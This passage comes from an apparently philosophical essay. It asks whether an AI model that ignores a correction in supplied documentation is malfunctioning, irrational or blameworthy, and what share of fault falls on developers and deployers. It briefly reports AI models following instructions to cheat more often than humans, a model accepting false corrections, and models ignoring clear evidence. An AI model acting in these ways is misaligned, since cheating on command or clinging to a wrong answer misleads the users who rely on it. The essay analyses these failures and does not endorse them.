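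An instruction never to change an answer when a user objects is different, because it contains no information about the page. It can give the model a practical reason to output "drops blank rows" but no reason to believe it. If the model becomes 0.79 confident that the function keeps blank rows but still outputs "drops blank rows" because of the instruction, its belief is rational and the company is at fault for the substandard output.

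Training might excuse a model in a different way. A model that learned to keep its position whatever the objection resembles Brown's reasoner who never learned to recognize the fallacy. But the training fully excuses the model only if it also left the model unable to do better. A bad upbringing, for example, may explain George's prejudice but leave him able to listen.

### Developers and deployers

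If the model isn't to blame, the people who built or deployed it may be. *Epistemic Complicity* (Boult 2024) distinguishes direct responsibility for a wrong from indirect responsibility for someone else's. Developers can be complicit in a model's wrongdoing only if the model is capable of wrongdoing. If it isn't, any responsibility they have is direct, like a manufacturer's for faulty brakes.

Özer thinks people are replacing humans, who bear responsibility, with systems that bear none. He reports a study by Köbis and colleagues in which people followed instructions to cheat 25–40% of the time and AI models did so 60–90% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers suggested aiming preventive measures mainly at the people who give the instructions. The same reasoning applies to someone who tells a model to reject corrections, since the model will probably comply.

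But a bad answer doesn't prove that a developer was careless. Training a model to accept corrections more readily can also make it more willing to accept false ones, as Gemma did when its adviser was no more accurate than chance. A developer who has tested for both failures and chosen a sensible compromise may not be at fault if the model occasionally ignores a document. Developers have much less of an excuse if they sell a model for answering questions from documentation, know that it routinely ignores the documentation, and could cheaply fix the problem.

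People can also share the fault. The developer may have rewarded stubbornness, the company may have deployed software that cuts off long pages, and the programmer may have used the answer without reading the documentation they pasted in.

### The charges in Cases A, C and D

The table assumes that the model has beliefs, that its reading capacity has the function of generating knowledge, and that it has no instruction to distrust users.

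| Charge | Case A: correction in the prompt | Case C: correction deep in a long prompt | Case D: correction one tool call away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substandard output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malfunction | Yes | Yes, if models of its type easily use such a sentence | Not in how it reads, though perhaps in how it decides when to look |
| Irrationality | Yes, if it read the page | Depends on the account of evidence | Not for ignoring the page, but perhaps for being too confident |
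| Blameworthiness | Only if it could have done better and is a fitting target | Very doubtful | Doubtful |

If the model in Case A read the page, then on internalism, E=K and the knowledge-indicator account alike, it has evidence that makes "keeps blank rows" at least 0.79 probable, so leaving its belief unchanged is irrational. The choice of account matters if the model skipped a page that similar models easily use, because its old answer may then be rational on E=K but not on Simion's account. A defender of E=K can still agree that something malfunctioned, because the model's reading capacity failed to acquire knowledge that was easy to get.

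Whether the model in Case C malfunctioned depends on which conditions are normal for it. If it developed its ability to read on documents of up to fifty pages, and the programmer gives it one of a thousand pages, missing one sentence may not be a malfunction, just as healthy lungs can struggle on a high mountain. But if models of its type find such sentences 95% of the time, the model has malfunctioned.

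Whether the model is irrational in Case C depends on the earlier verdicts about whether it had the evidence. For an internalist, that depends on whether some question would lead this model to the sentence, and for Simion, on whether similar models find it without help. On E=K, the charge of irrationality probably fails. Blame is hard to defend on any of these accounts, because the sentence had no effect on the processing that led to the answer, whereas Maud considers the television pictures and dismisses them.

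In Case D, the correction never reaches the model, so its reading capacity is like healthy lungs in a room without oxygen. But the model may have other evidence that it should look for a correction. Simion describes two versions of a doctor who still believes an outdated theory that stress causes stomach ulcers. One works in a remote village without internet access, where colleagues who have always been reliable assure him that nothing has changed. The other works in a big city and has plenty of evidence that new studies exist, but doesn't bother to read them. Simion thinks only the village doctor is justified, because the city doctor is in a position to know that he should read the new studies.

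If the prompt mentions that the library changed recently and that the model can get the current documentation with one tool call, the model is like the city doctor. Its confidence in an old memory is irrational given what it has already read, and all three accounts can agree on this if the model took in those two facts. If the prompt gives no hint of a change and the model has good reason to think the function is stable, it is like the village doctor. If the company knew about the change and left it out of the prompt, the company is at fault.
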